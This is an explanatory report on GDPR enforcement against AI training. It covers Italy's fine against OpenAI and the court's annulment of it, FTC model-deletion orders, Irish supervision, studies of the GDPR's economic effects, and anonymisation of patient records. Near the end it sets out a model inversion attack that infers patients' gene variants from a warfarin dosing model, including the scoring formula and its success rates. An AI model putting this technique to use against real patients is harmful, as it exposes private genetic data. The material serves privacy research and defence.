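A bank that wrongly treats its loan model as anonymous may be using personal data unlawfully, and its regulator can fine it or restrict its use of the model. Europe's best-known attempt to penalise an AI developer is Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained on text from the internet and its users rather than on medical or bank records, but a hospital must also have a legal basis before it starts training. A court annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI's training was lawful.

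### Italy's case against ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of payment cards. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation that soon went well beyond the bug. According to its final decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante was concerned that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, had not told people it was doing so, gave out false information about them, and did not check users' ages. On 30 March the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended the service there.

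On 11 April the Garante offered to lift the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions. OpenAI had to explain how it trained on people's data, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT, and give them a way to object. It had to let people correct false information about themselves, or have their data erased if correction was technically impossible. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or legitimate interests instead. The remaining conditions included age checks and an information campaign in the Italian media.

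By the end of April OpenAI had chosen legitimate interests as its legal basis, published a privacy notice about training and created an objection form. It told the Garante that it was still researching how to correct false information. It later said that it limited the personal data in its training set by excluding websites that held a lot of it, and by using software to remove personal details when it fine-tuned the model. The order required OpenAI to run a media campaign and to agree the content with the Garante first. OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and placed notices in two papers, but did not get the Garante's agreement beforehand.

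The Garante adopted its final decision on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described the fine as the first for generative AI under the GDPR. The Garante found that OpenAI had not reported the March breach to it, had given people inadequate information, had launched without a system to verify ages, and had not carried out the campaign. It also found that OpenAI could not show it had identified a legal basis for training before it began processing the data. The first draft of OpenAI's impact assessment dated from 24 February 2023, almost three months after the launch.

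That last finding is narrow, because a company can break the law by failing to choose and document a legal basis in time, even if a suitable one existed. The Garante therefore did not need to decide whether legitimate interests could ever justify training a chatbot on the public internet. Besides the fine, it ordered a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites, but OpenAI kept its models.

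### Why the court annulled the fine

A company that operates across the EU normally deals with one lead regulator, in the country where it has its main European base. This arrangement is called the one-stop shop. A company with no European base has no lead regulator, so any national authority can act against it. OpenAI had no European base when it launched ChatGPT. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) formally recognised that subsidiary as OpenAI's European base on 15 February 2024. By then the Garante had started sanction proceedings, but it did not reach a decision for another nine months.

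The Garante argued that it could still penalise infringements completed before February 2024, and said it had sent Ireland its files on continuing ones. The Court of Rome (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026) rejected this argument. It relied on a 2019 opinion in which the EDPB advised that a pending case should move to the new lead regulator if a company sets up a European base before a final decision. The Garante pointed out that the opinion "mainly" concerned continuing infringements, but the court replied that this wording did not exclude completed ones.

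The court decided the case on this ground alone, out of the ten OpenAI had raised, and never examined the legal basis for training, the privacy notices or the size of the fine. Legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga made the same point when the full reasons came out in May, PPC Land reports. The judgment therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI's training was legal, and the annulled decision can't be cited as proof that it was illegal.

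The ruling gives a company under investigation a reason to open an Irish office quickly. OpenAI incorporated its subsidiary four days after the breach, although PPC Land notes that the court made no finding about its motive. The timing may well be a coincidence, since most large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland and OpenAI incorporated there before the Garante issued its ban. A hospital that treats patients in one country could not use this route, because its national regulator would remain responsible for it. A bank with customers in several EU countries would have a lead regulator, usually in the country where it has its head office.

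There is no sign of an appeal so far. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reported in March that the Garante was waiting for the court's reasons before deciding whether to appeal. Those reasons have been public since 28 May, and the case timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* ends with the annulment. Ireland does not appear to have taken up the case either. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists three new inquiries, none of them into OpenAI. One concerns the social network X's use of Europeans' data to train AI, and another concerns the security of children's health records at a Dublin hospital. Four years after ChatGPT's launch, Europe still has no binding decision on whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully.

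### When unlawful training affects the finished model

Even if the fine had survived, OpenAI could have paid it and kept using the models. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB advised that a regulator can go further and order a developer to erase the part of a dataset that it processed unlawfully or, where that is not possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. The order has to be proportionate, and the regulator may consider whether the developer could fix the problem in another way, such as by retraining the model.

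The opinion also covers three scenarios for whether anyone may keep using a model after unlawful training. For example, a hospital might train a model on patient notes without a valid legal basis.

In one scenario, the model still contains personal data and the hospital uses it on its own wards. Regulators have to decide case by case whether training and use are separate purposes, and how far the original breach affects the later use. If the developer relies on legitimate interests to justify the later use, as a private clinic might, the regulator counts the breach against it when weighing those interests against the patients' rights.

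A hospital that acquires a model containing personal data must make a reasonable check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. It should ask where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has already found a breach, and it should check more thoroughly when the risks to patients are greater. If it skips this check, its own use of the model may be unlawful, even though it never saw the training records.

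The remaining scenario is the most favourable to developers. If the hospital makes the model truly anonymous before anyone uses it, the GDPR no longer applies to the model, and the unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful. The hospital can still face a fine for the original training.

This gives developers a good reason to use techniques such as differential privacy, since a model that reveals nothing about individuals is much safer from later disputes about its training data. It also gives them an incentive to train on records they have no right to use, because they could anonymise the result and keep most of the commercial benefit. Regulators can respond with a large fine for the training stage, but fines have been the least effective part of the system against AI developers.

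### American orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, went further in 2019, when it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy data it had obtained deceptively from Facebook users, along with any algorithms derived from that data. The company was already bankrupt and did not defend the case, so the order had little practical effect, but it set a pattern for later settlements.

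Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, settled with the FTC in 2021. The FTC alleged that the company had told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, although it was on by default for most of them. Everalbum had also used faces from users' photos to develop face-recognition technology that it sold to other businesses, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement imposed no fine but required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos from closed accounts, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent, and any face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos or videos.

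The 2022 case against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, is closer to medicine. WW's Kurbo app helped children as young as eight manage their weight, and recorded their food, exercise and weight. The FTC alleged that WW and Kurbo collected this information without properly notifying parents and getting their consent. The companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data collected illegally from children under 13, and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

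In December 2023 the FTC settled with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition in hundreds of shops to look for suspected shoplifters. The system wrongly flagged thousands of customers, and staff followed some of them, searched them or told them to leave. Rite Aid had to delete the images it had collected for the system and any algorithms developed with them, and tell third parties to do the same. The FTC also banned it for five years from using face recognition for security. The order did not cover its medical records.

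A later health case dealt with records instead of models. In 2024 the online mental-health company Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million over its handling of patients' data. It also agreed to delete most of the data it did not need for treatment, payment or running its services, unless patients agreed to let it keep the data.

The FTC wants to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have had, so its deletion orders can cover a model even if nobody could extract a record from it. Under the EDPB's third scenario, by contrast, a European company could keep using the same model. A developer with American customers therefore can't rely on anonymisation alone to protect a model it trained on improperly obtained data.

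Two of these companies had already moved away from the affected systems by the time they settled. Rite Aid stopped using its system in 2020, three years before the settlement. Everalbum had closed the Ever app and renamed itself Paravision, which said when the settlement became public that its latest model did not use Ever users' data. In Italy, the Garante investigated the versions of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but by the time it announced the fine, OpenAI had replaced GPT-3.5 in the free service. An order to delete only GPT-3.5 would have affected OpenAI very little. To have much effect, a deletion order has to arrive quickly or also cover newer models built with the same data.

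These American orders also came from settlements or an undefended case, so no court tested the FTC's power to demand deletion in a contested case.

### Comparing a fine with deletion

A simple calculation shows why deletion could nevertheless matter more to a company than a fine. Suppose a lender is about to train a credit model on old customer records. Establishing a proper legal basis would cost it €300,000 in legal work and delay. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The expected cost $E$ of skipping that work is

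$$E = p\,[F + q\,(R + L)]$$

where $p$ is the chance that a regulator penalises the lender, $F$ is the fine, $q$ is the chance that the penalty includes deletion, $R$ is the cost of retraining, and $L$ is what the lender loses while it has no model.

Suppose the chance of enforcement, $p$, is 2% and the fine is €5 million. If regulators never order deletion, the expected cost is €100,000, and the lender saves money by breaking the law. The fine alone would remove that saving only if the chance of enforcement rose to 6%.

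If every penalty also included deletion, the company would have to retrain the model lawfully, which would cost €4 million and take nine months. The model earns €2 million a month, so the company would also lose €18 million in earnings. The total penalty would rise to €27 million, mostly because of the lost earnings, and the expected cost would be €540,000, making compliance clearly cheaper.

The result depends heavily on $q$, the share of penalties that include deletion. If $q$ is only 10%, the expected cost of not complying is €144,000, and the lender is again better off taking the risk. Compliance becomes cheaper only when $q$ exceeds about 45%. The result also depends on how fast the lender can recover. If it could retrain in two weeks for €500,000, the expected cost would be only €130,000 even if every penalty included deletion. A lender that kept an older, lawful model in reserve would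 lose even less.

The calculation leaves out compensation claims, bad publicity and the lender's attitude to risk. A small company might spend the €300,000 even when the average cost of breaking the law is lower, because a €27 million loss would close it down. If a hospital loses a model, doctors may catch some diseases later. Deletion would then do more harm, but the threat would also be less believable, because a regulator that has to act proportionately will hesitate to destroy a model that helps patients.

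The same reasoning applies to Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. The ban immediately stopped OpenAI from offering its product in a large market, and OpenAI made most of the required changes within a month, even though the ban involved no fine or deletion.

### What Irish supervision changed

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has mostly tried to change AI products before their launch. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, published in September 2026, covers this work from 2021 to 2025. The report describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which companies show the regulator their plans before they start processing the data. The regulator reviews the risks and recommends changes.

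In those five years the DPC dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services, including language models, recommendation systems and face recognition. The companies included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Most of these engagements ended in recommendations, according to the DPC's announcement of the report (Data Protection Commission, 2026). In an earlier entry for an international privacy award, the Data Protection Commission (2025) counted 97 recommendations to a group of firms that also included OpenAI. The workload has grown quickly. Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI*, reported from a conference in Dublin that AI now makes up 25% of the regulator's engagement with companies, and that generative AI accounts for 79% of that.

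The regulator says it secured improvements in the legal basis for processing, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children. Transparency was a particularly common problem, coming up in 72% of the supervision function's decisions, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. Some companies had reasons for secrecy that would also apply to banks. Criminals who learn that a fraud detector exists, or how it works, may find a way around it. The regulator accepted that this could happen, but told companies that explaining the system afterwards does not remove their duty to inform people beforehand. A bank would probably have to tell customers that it trains a fraud detector on their payments, though it may not have to reveal which patterns raise an alarm.

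More recently, the Data Protection Commission has intervened over AI agents, which carry out tasks for users and may need access to their email and messages. On 4 December 2026 it announced in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages obtained through such tools. The regulator considers such training a breach of the GDPR, partly because it would include messages from people who never agreed to use the agent and probably do not know about it.

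The regulator was less definite about health and other special category data. Several companies have promised not to train on such data, but the regulator allows it if a company fully complies with the GDPR, which in practice means finding an Article 9 exemption. Discussions on this continue. The statement does not name the companies that made promises or explain how the regulator will check them. The regulator says only that it will work to ensure the companies keep their promises and will take further action where necessary.

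### Whether this is enough to deter anyone

Critics have plenty of evidence that GDPR fines are a weak threat. Only 1.3% of cases across the European Economic Area ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023, according to EDPB data reported by PPC Land. The DPC has issued €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, but noyb said in 2025 that only 0.6% of its fines had been collected. Portugal's regulator opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines, worth €47,000 in total. Courts have also annulled large fines. Days before the OpenAI judgment, a court in Luxembourg annulled Amazon's €746 million fine, although it largely upheld the finding that Amazon had broken the law.

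Some of these figures overstate the problem. The 1.3% covers cases of every kind, many of them presumably minor complaints, so it is a poor measure of the risk to a company that trains on a million medical records. Companies may still have to pay the uncollected fines, because many are being challenged in court and Irish fines need a court's confirmation first. The Garante has also continued to fine AI companies. It fined Character Technologies, whose chatbots imitate characters, €158,000, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*. That sum is probably too small to worry a large developer.

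The case for supervision rests on what companies changed. The Cross-Border Data Forum harshly criticizes the lack of surviving fines but credits regulators with several results. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' public posts after pressure from the DPC. When it went ahead almost a year later, it gave people clearer notices and a better way to object, removed identifying details from the data, and filtered the model's outputs. In August 2024 the DPC asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok, and the following month X agreed to stop permanently.

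These are substantial changes, and a fine two years later might not have achieved them. But regulators got the clearest ones by stopping a product or threatening to. The Garante had already banned ChatGPT when OpenAI rewrote its notices, and X gave way only after the DPC went to court. The evidence for purely voluntary advice is weaker because it comes mainly from the regulator that gave it. Its count of 97 recommendations does not show how many the companies followed, or what they would have done anyway.

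Supervision also produces few public rules. A hospital can't easily tell from Meta's change of plans whether its own legal basis for training on patient notes would survive a challenge. It would have learned more from a reasoned decision against OpenAI that was upheld on its merits. The Irish process also concentrates on multinational technology companies, while a regional hospital or small bank will deal with a national regulator that may have little time to review its model before launch.

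The risk of deletion probably deters companies less than its severity suggests. European regulators can order a model deleted but have rarely been seen to do so, and in the worked example even a one-in-ten chance of deletion did not change the lender's decision. A ban on a product already in use looks like the stronger threat, since it costs the developer money immediately and the regulator can lift it once the developer complies.

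## How firms changed their data use after the GDPR

Fines may be too rare to deter a lender that weighs their expected cost, but European firms still changed how they used data once the GDPR applied. The broadest evidence comes from a large cloud-computing provider's billing records, which show how much storage and computing time each customer bought each month. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to compare 16,281 European firms with 16,409 American ones.

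The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. For example, if European firms increased their storage from 100 units to 120 after May 2018 while similar American firms went from 100 to 150, the European firms would be storing 20% less than if they had kept pace. This gap measures the law's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. The researchers therefore compared firms in the same industry that had used similar amounts of storage, and found no significant difference in their trends before the GDPR. They excluded multinationals, because the law covers only some of their data, and ended the study period in March 2020 to keep the pandemic from distorting the results.

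In the first year, European firms stored 12.9% less data than the comparison predicted, and in the second year 25.7% less. Their computing fell by 7.8% and then 15.4%. (These are differences in logarithms. As ordinary percentages, the second-year falls are about 23% and 14%.)

The fall in computing suggests that firms gave up some data they had been using, since deleting only old, unopened files would have barely reduced computing use. They do not seem to have simply moved the work elsewhere, because the results were similar for firms that used only this provider and for start-ups, which seldom own servers.

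The billing records don't show what the files contained. A terabyte of chest scans costs the same to store as a terabyte of old invoices, so the study cannot establish whether a firm kept less personal data or less data of every kind. It also cannot establish whether any firm's model got worse.

### The implied cost of data

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how much more expensive the law had made data. The cloud provider's prices did not rise faster in Europe than in America, so the extra cost had to come from duties such as securing data, keeping records and answering customers' requests, and from the risk of penalties. They treated it as a hidden surcharge $\tau$ on the price of storage. In their model, a firm that minimises its costs chooses data $D$ and computing $C$ so that

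$$\frac{D}{C} = k\left(\frac{p_D(1+\tau)}{p_C}\right)^{-\sigma}$$

where $p_D$ and $p_C$ are the prices of storage and computing, $k$ reflects how much the firm's work depends on data, and $\sigma$ measures how easily it can replace one input with the other. The estimates of $\sigma$ ran from 0.32 in manufacturing to 0.44 in software. These are low values, which means that firms need data and computing together and change the ratio only reluctantly. A small change in the ratio therefore implies a large surcharge. If $\sigma$ is 0.4, for example, a firm that cuts its ratio by 8% is behaving as if data had become about 23% more expensive.

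The GDPR's estimated surcharge on data averaged 22.4%. It was highest in software, at 28.1%, and lower for larger firms. Because data makes up a small part of most firms' costs, total production costs rose by only 0.08% in manufacturing and 0.62% in software. The increase totals €18.1 billion a year across all European firms in these industries.

These averages are a poor guide to a company whose main product is a diagnostic model, because data makes up a far larger share of its costs. They leave out fixed costs, such as a data-protection officer's salary, and any innovation the law prevented, but they also leave out the value of the privacy people gained.

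### Travellers who disappeared from the data

A narrower study, *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023), comes closer to measuring the GDPR's effect on a model. It uses data from a company that works for online travel agencies. When someone searches for a flight, the company predicts whether they will buy from that website. If a purchase looks unlikely, it shows them adverts from rival agencies. The company recognises visitors by cookies, small files that websites store in a browser. Under the GDPR, European visitors could refuse these cookies, and those who did disappeared from the company's records.

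Aridor and colleagues compared European websites with websites in countries not covered by the GDPR from April to July 2018. The number of cookies on the European sites fell by about 12.5%. The remaining visitors were also 8% more trackable, meaning that a larger share of their cookies reappeared in later weeks.

One explanation is that people consented only on websites they trusted and used often, so occasional visitors dropped out of the data. The other is that the GDPR let people who already deleted or blocked cookies refuse tracking altogether. Previously, someone who deleted or blocked cookies before each of five searches appeared as five visitors who each came once and never returned. Refusing tracking removed all five from the data, so a 12.5% fall in cookies does not necessarily mean that 12.5% fewer people were tracked.

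Advertising prices help to distinguish between the two explanations. If only loyal customers had remained, they would have been hard to lure to a rival website, and advertisers should have paid less to reach them, but the average bid rose by about 12%. The other explanation, that people who used to block cookies now refuse tracking, could account for the rise. Suppose five people click on an advert and three of them buy, but one of the buyers blocks cookies. The advertiser can connect only two purchases to the five clicks, so the success rate appears to be 40%. If that buyer refuses tracking and never sees the advert, the advertiser counts two purchases from four clicks, or 50%. Its customers seem more valuable, although none of them has changed their behaviour. Aridor and colleagues favour this explanation but also found signs of the other, and they warn that the evidence is not conclusive.

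### Whether predictions got worse

The company's model ranked buyers above non-buyers about as well as before. Its AUROC rose by 1.2 percentage points, but the change was not statistically significant. Given the reported uncertainty, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 3. This is fairly strong evidence against a large loss of accuracy and weak evidence of a gain.

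The mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, did rise significantly. Aridor and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change in the mix of visitors. Only about 10% of searches led to a purchase, so the model usually predicted a low probability. A model that gives everyone a 10% chance has a squared error of 0.81 for each buyer and 0.01 for each non-buyer. If the share of buyers grows, its average error rises, even though it is no worse at judging either group. The share of buyers grew by about 0.9 percentage points, and the model was slow to adjust. This growth looks slightly too small to explain the whole increase in error, but both estimates are imprecise.

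A hospital could have the same problem. If the patients who consent are sicker than those who refuse, a model may still rank patients correctly by risk but get their probabilities wrong. A doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 20% would treat the wrong number of people. The hospital can usually correct this by recalibrating the model on recent patients.

The travel data provide a test of Soh's argument that legal limits can remove noise. Visitors who deleted their cookies had filled the company's records with people who did not exist. The company could not remove these records itself without also deleting genuine new customers who had visited only once. When privacy-conscious visitors refused tracking, their refusal removed this noise. The law therefore improved part of the data, which may have offset the loss of volume. The result supports the claim that less data need not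 make a model worse, but it does not establish that the model improved.

Medical data would probably not behave the same way. Unlike the false record created by a deleted cookie, an unusual patient's record is true and may be one of very few examples of a disease. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 patients, 40 of whom have a rare disease, and 12.5% of patients both with and without the disease refuse consent. The hospital loses 5 of its 40 cases and 12,495 other records. Losing the other records would hardly affect the accuracy of a model trained on the data, but losing the five cases may well make it less accurate for the rare disease.

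The AUROC also covers only the visitors who stayed in the data. A travel company that can no longer track a customer loses some advertising (clicks fell by 13.5%), but a hospital still has to treat a patient who refused to share data. If people with HIV refuse more often than others, the model may work badly for them, and a test on consenting patients would not reveal the problem.

The cloud records also show a fall in computing, which suggests that firms gave up useful data as well as unneeded data. This is evidence against the more optimistic version of Soh's argument. The bank telemarketing experiment by Ganesh and colleagues is more encouraging, but an algorithm chose which data to delete in that experiment, and patients who refuse consent will not base their choice on the model's accuracy.

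Soh also argues that a company might profit from a slightly less accurate model if using lawful data makes people trust it more, since even a perfect classifier earns nothing if nobody uses it. This is plausible, particularly in medicine, but Soh offers no measurements.

### Drug trials and AI development

Evidence on health research is less favourable to the law. Kang and Kao (2025) compared drug companies that had relied heavily on European trial sites before the GDPR with companies that had not. The more exposed companies started fewer clinical trials, enrolled fewer patients and used fewer sites, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *GDPR is worse than you had thought* (2025). Fewer trials mean fewer carefully collected records to learn from later. But the finding may not apply to training models on records hospitals already hold, and the comparison would also reflect any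 other change that affected the same companies at the same time.

Several researchers have used patent counts to study the GDPR's effect on AI. In *Data-Biased Innovation*, Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024) sorted AI technologies by how much data they need and examined patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. After the GDPR, applicants with more exposure to European markets filed more patents on data-saving methods and fewer on data-intensive ones. Firms based in the EU accounted for most of the shift. Gaskell's *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?* gives synthetic data generation as an example of a data-saving method. Overall AI patenting in the EU appears to have fallen, and established companies strengthened their position.

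Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025), in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, also found less AI patenting in countries under the GDPR than elsewhere. The Bay Area Council, a business group, puts the decline at more than 10% in *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation*. Comparisons between countries are less reliable than comparisons between similar firms, because an AI boom outside Europe can look like a European decline. Yoon and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier research is mixed, and that some studies found that firms responded to the GDPR by spending more on research and filing more patents.

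Investors may have contributed to the decline. PPC Land's *How Europe's privacy gamble is costing billions in lost tech investment* reports that cross-border venture investment fell over 10 percentage points more for data-related companies, including AI companies, than for others.

Patents show what inventors hope to protect, which may have little to do with how well a model works. A data-saving method counts as one patent whether it matches the accuracy of the method it replaces or falls well short of it.

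### The law and its enforcement

All these studies measure the effect of the GDPR as a whole, so they cannot show how much of the change came from fear of penalties. A bank might delete old records because of a possible fine, because its lawyers found no legal basis for keeping them, or because a large client demanded it.

Demirer and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of enforcement by comparing countries with strict and lenient regulators, but the result was inconclusive. In the second year, storage fell by 6.3 percentage points more in the stricter countries, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. Their measure of strictness was also weak because it came from a 2008 survey of how firms perceived their national regulator, ten years before anyone could issue a GDPR fine.

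Comparing Britain with the EU is more suggestive, because Britain kept a very similar law after leaving. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) examined 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, relative to the United States. GovAI attributes the gap to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to regulators who took longer to explain how the rules apply to language models, but it cannot determine how much each contributed. A company that is unsure of the rules may delay a product even if it expects no fine.

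GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation, mainly data protection law. It had to infer the reasons from public sources, and a company may blame a regulator rather than admit that its product was not ready. The problem has also faded, since none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or Britain in the first five months of 2026.

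### Why developers adopt privacy techniques

Few surveys have asked developers why a hospital chose federated learning or why a bank paid for encrypted computation. The closest one, described in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, asked developers at small European technology companies about regulation in general. A third had removed or downgraded features to comply, largely because of data handling and safety checks, while 60% had made no such changes. The figures do not show how many switched to a privacy technique instead, or whether the downgraded features made worse predictions.

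The patent shift that Frey and colleagues found is consistent with the law pushing developers towards methods that need less data. But a company may also want such methods because data is expensive to collect and label, or because it has too few customers to supply the data other methods need.

The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of separate results for banks. Demirer and colleagues had 2,057 finance and insurance firms in their full sample but combined them with other industries in a group whose storage fell by 35.4% in the second year. Banks have to keep many records under other laws, such as those against money laundering, so they may have had less freedom to cut their data than retailers in the same group.

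## Warfarin dosing from protected patient records

Researchers have tested privacy techniques on patient records to see how they change a model's predictions. The oldest technique is to alter the records before training, and a common standard for how far to alter them is k-anonymity. *Dicing with data* defines a table as k-anonymous if each record is indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. If k is 5, every patient looks the same as at least four others.

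The standard applies only to quasi-identifiers, such as age and postcode. *An Interdisciplinary Exploration of Trade-offs Between Energy, Privacy and Accuracy* (de Reus, Dresen and colleagues, 2024) describes these as details that could compromise privacy when linked with other data. A hospital first deletes names and patient numbers. It then replaces exact values of the quasi-identifiers with ranges (generalisation) and deletes whatever still stands out (suppression). It usually leaves the medical facts unchanged.

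### What a small table loses

Suppose a hospital has seven patients who take warfarin, a blood thinner, and wants a k of 3. The gene VKORC1 affects how much warfarin a person needs, and patients with the A/A variant usually need less.

| Patient | Age | Postcode | Weight (kg) | VKORC1 | Daily dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 → 50–59 | 4011 → 4010–4019 | 88 → 80–99 | G/G | 6.5 mg |
| 2 | 57 → 50–59 | 4013 → 4010–4019 | 81 → 80–99 | A/G | 5.0 mg |
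| 3 | 59 → 50–59 | 4018 → 4010–4019 | 94 → 80–99 | G/G | 7.0 mg |
| 4 | 71 → 70–79 | 4022 → 4020–4029 | 63 → 50–69 | A/A | 2.5 mg |
| 5 | 76 → 70–79 | 4025 → 4020–4029 | 58 → 50–69 | A/A | 3.5 mg |
| 6 | 78 → 70–79 | 4027 → 4020–4029 | 69 → 50–69 | A/A | 2.0 mg |
| 7 | 34 → deleted | 4031 → deleted | 112 → deleted | deleted | deleted |

Losing the exact postcode does not affect a dosing model, but age and weight both help to predict the dose, and the model can no longer distinguish an 81 kg patient from a 94 kg one. Losing patient 7 matters more, because this was the only young, heavy patient and the only one who needed more than 7 mg. A model trained on the remaining six will probably recommend too low a dose for similar patients.

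The table also protects its patients less well than it seems to. All three people in the older group have the A/A variant, so a neighbour who knows that a 76-year-old from that area is in the table learns her variant without finding her row. Stricter versions of the standard, such as l-diversity, require some variety within each group. The exact doses are also a problem because each one is unique, and the EDPB's draft guidelines include a check for any unique combination of values. The hospital could turn doses into ranges too, but that would make the value the model has to learn to predict less precise.

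### Accuracy on altered tables

Mild alterations to patient data can have very little effect on a model's accuracy. In *Exploring the tradeoff between data privacy and utility*, researchers fitted logistic regressions to a clinical dataset and to 19 de-identified versions of it. The AUROC ranged from 69.5% to 78.7%. Only two versions did significantly worse than the original. Removing columns had left both with seven predictors, while the fullest versions kept 13. The others may also have lost some accuracy, but too little for the test to detect.

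The amount of data that must be removed depends on k. *An Open Source Python Library for Anonymizing Sensitive Data* reports a test on a stroke dataset in which the software could delete at most 20% of the records. Raising k from 2 to 10 increased the share of records deleted from 10% to 16% and the number of emptied columns from two to six. Because of the cap on deletions, the software met the stricter standard mostly by removing information about the remaining patients.

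The losses in *Synthetic Data* (2024) were larger. A classifier was right 68% of the time after training on a table with a k of 5, and 64% with a k of 20, which is close to the score for always giving the most common answer. The anonymisation method deleted records, so a higher k left fewer to learn from. Training on synthetic records from the BayNet generator gave 72%, but BayNet has no formal privacy guarantee, so this result does not make synthetic data the better choice in general. With two generators that do use differential privacy, accuracy rose with epsilon, as expected.

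General measures of data quality predict these losses poorly. The table with a k of 5 scored 97% for statistical resemblance to the original, as high as the better of two BayNet tables, yet the classifier trained on it was 4 percentage points less accurate. Šarčević and Mayer compared several of these measures with the F1 scores of models trained on tables with a k of 3, and found little correlation. A hospital therefore has to train the model to find out how much accuracy it has lost to anonymisation. If it already knows which model it wants, it can choose the ranges to suit that model, which *Dicing with data* recommends to preserve more accuracy.

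### A model that sets doses

In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) estimated how many patients a less accurate warfarin dosing model would harm, which none of these scores measures. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Doctors normally start everyone on the same dose, then adjust it over weeks or months based on how quickly the blood clots. They measure clotting with the international normalized ratio (INR), which is about 1 without treatment and should be between 2 and 3 for most patients on warfarin.

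A model that gets the first dose nearly right could shorten the risky period. To build such a model, the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium collected patient records from 21 sites in nine countries. The records included age, height, weight, race, other medicines, stable warfarin dose, and variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Fredrikson and colleagues used the records of 2,644 of these patients for training and 853 for testing. The data were already public in de-identified form, with the patients' consent, so the researchers treated them as a stand-in for records that a hospital would have to keep private.

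The model was a linear regression, which adds up a contribution from each characteristic. The consortium had found that it did at least as well as more complex methods. In the consortium's version, the total is the square root of the weekly dose in milligrams. Fredrikson and colleagues showed in their conference slides that the A/A variant lowers this total by about 1.7. If a patient with the G/G variant has a total of 6, or 36 mg a week, an otherwise identical patient with A/A has a total of 4.3, or about 18.5 mg a week.

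Anyone can also run this calculation backwards. If the patient's age and weight suggest 36 mg for G/G and 18.5 mg for A/A, and the patient actually takes 19 mg, then A/A is the better guess. This is model inversion, and the study introduced the term. The attacker needs the model, the patient's stable dose, some basic facts about the patient, and published statistics on how common each characteristic is. The original records are unnecessary. The attacker lists every possible complete record $x$ that fits the known facts, and scores each gene variant $g$:

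$$\text{score}(g) = \sum_{x\,:\,x_{\text{gene}} = g} \pi(y, f(x)) \prod_i p_i(x_i)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the dose the model predicts for that record, $y$ is the patient's actual dose, and $\pi(y, f(x))$ is the probability of that dose given the prediction. The product multiplies the frequencies of the values in the record. The attacker picks the variant with the highest score.

For VKORC1, this attack identified the correct variant for up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. A classifier trained directly to predict the variant was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than the attack. For CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than guessing, because three quarters of patients have the same variant and a linear model predicts the rest poorly.

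### Privacy budgets and simulated patients

Fredrikson and colleagues then tested differential privacy as a defence, using two of the best methods available at the time. The first, the functional mechanism, adds noise to the formula that a regression minimises during training. The second groups patients who have the same characteristics, adds noise to the number in each group, and generates a synthetic table from the noisy counts. The researchers trained an ordinary regression on that table. They built 100 private models with each method at each of five epsilons: 0.25, 1, 5, 20 and 100.

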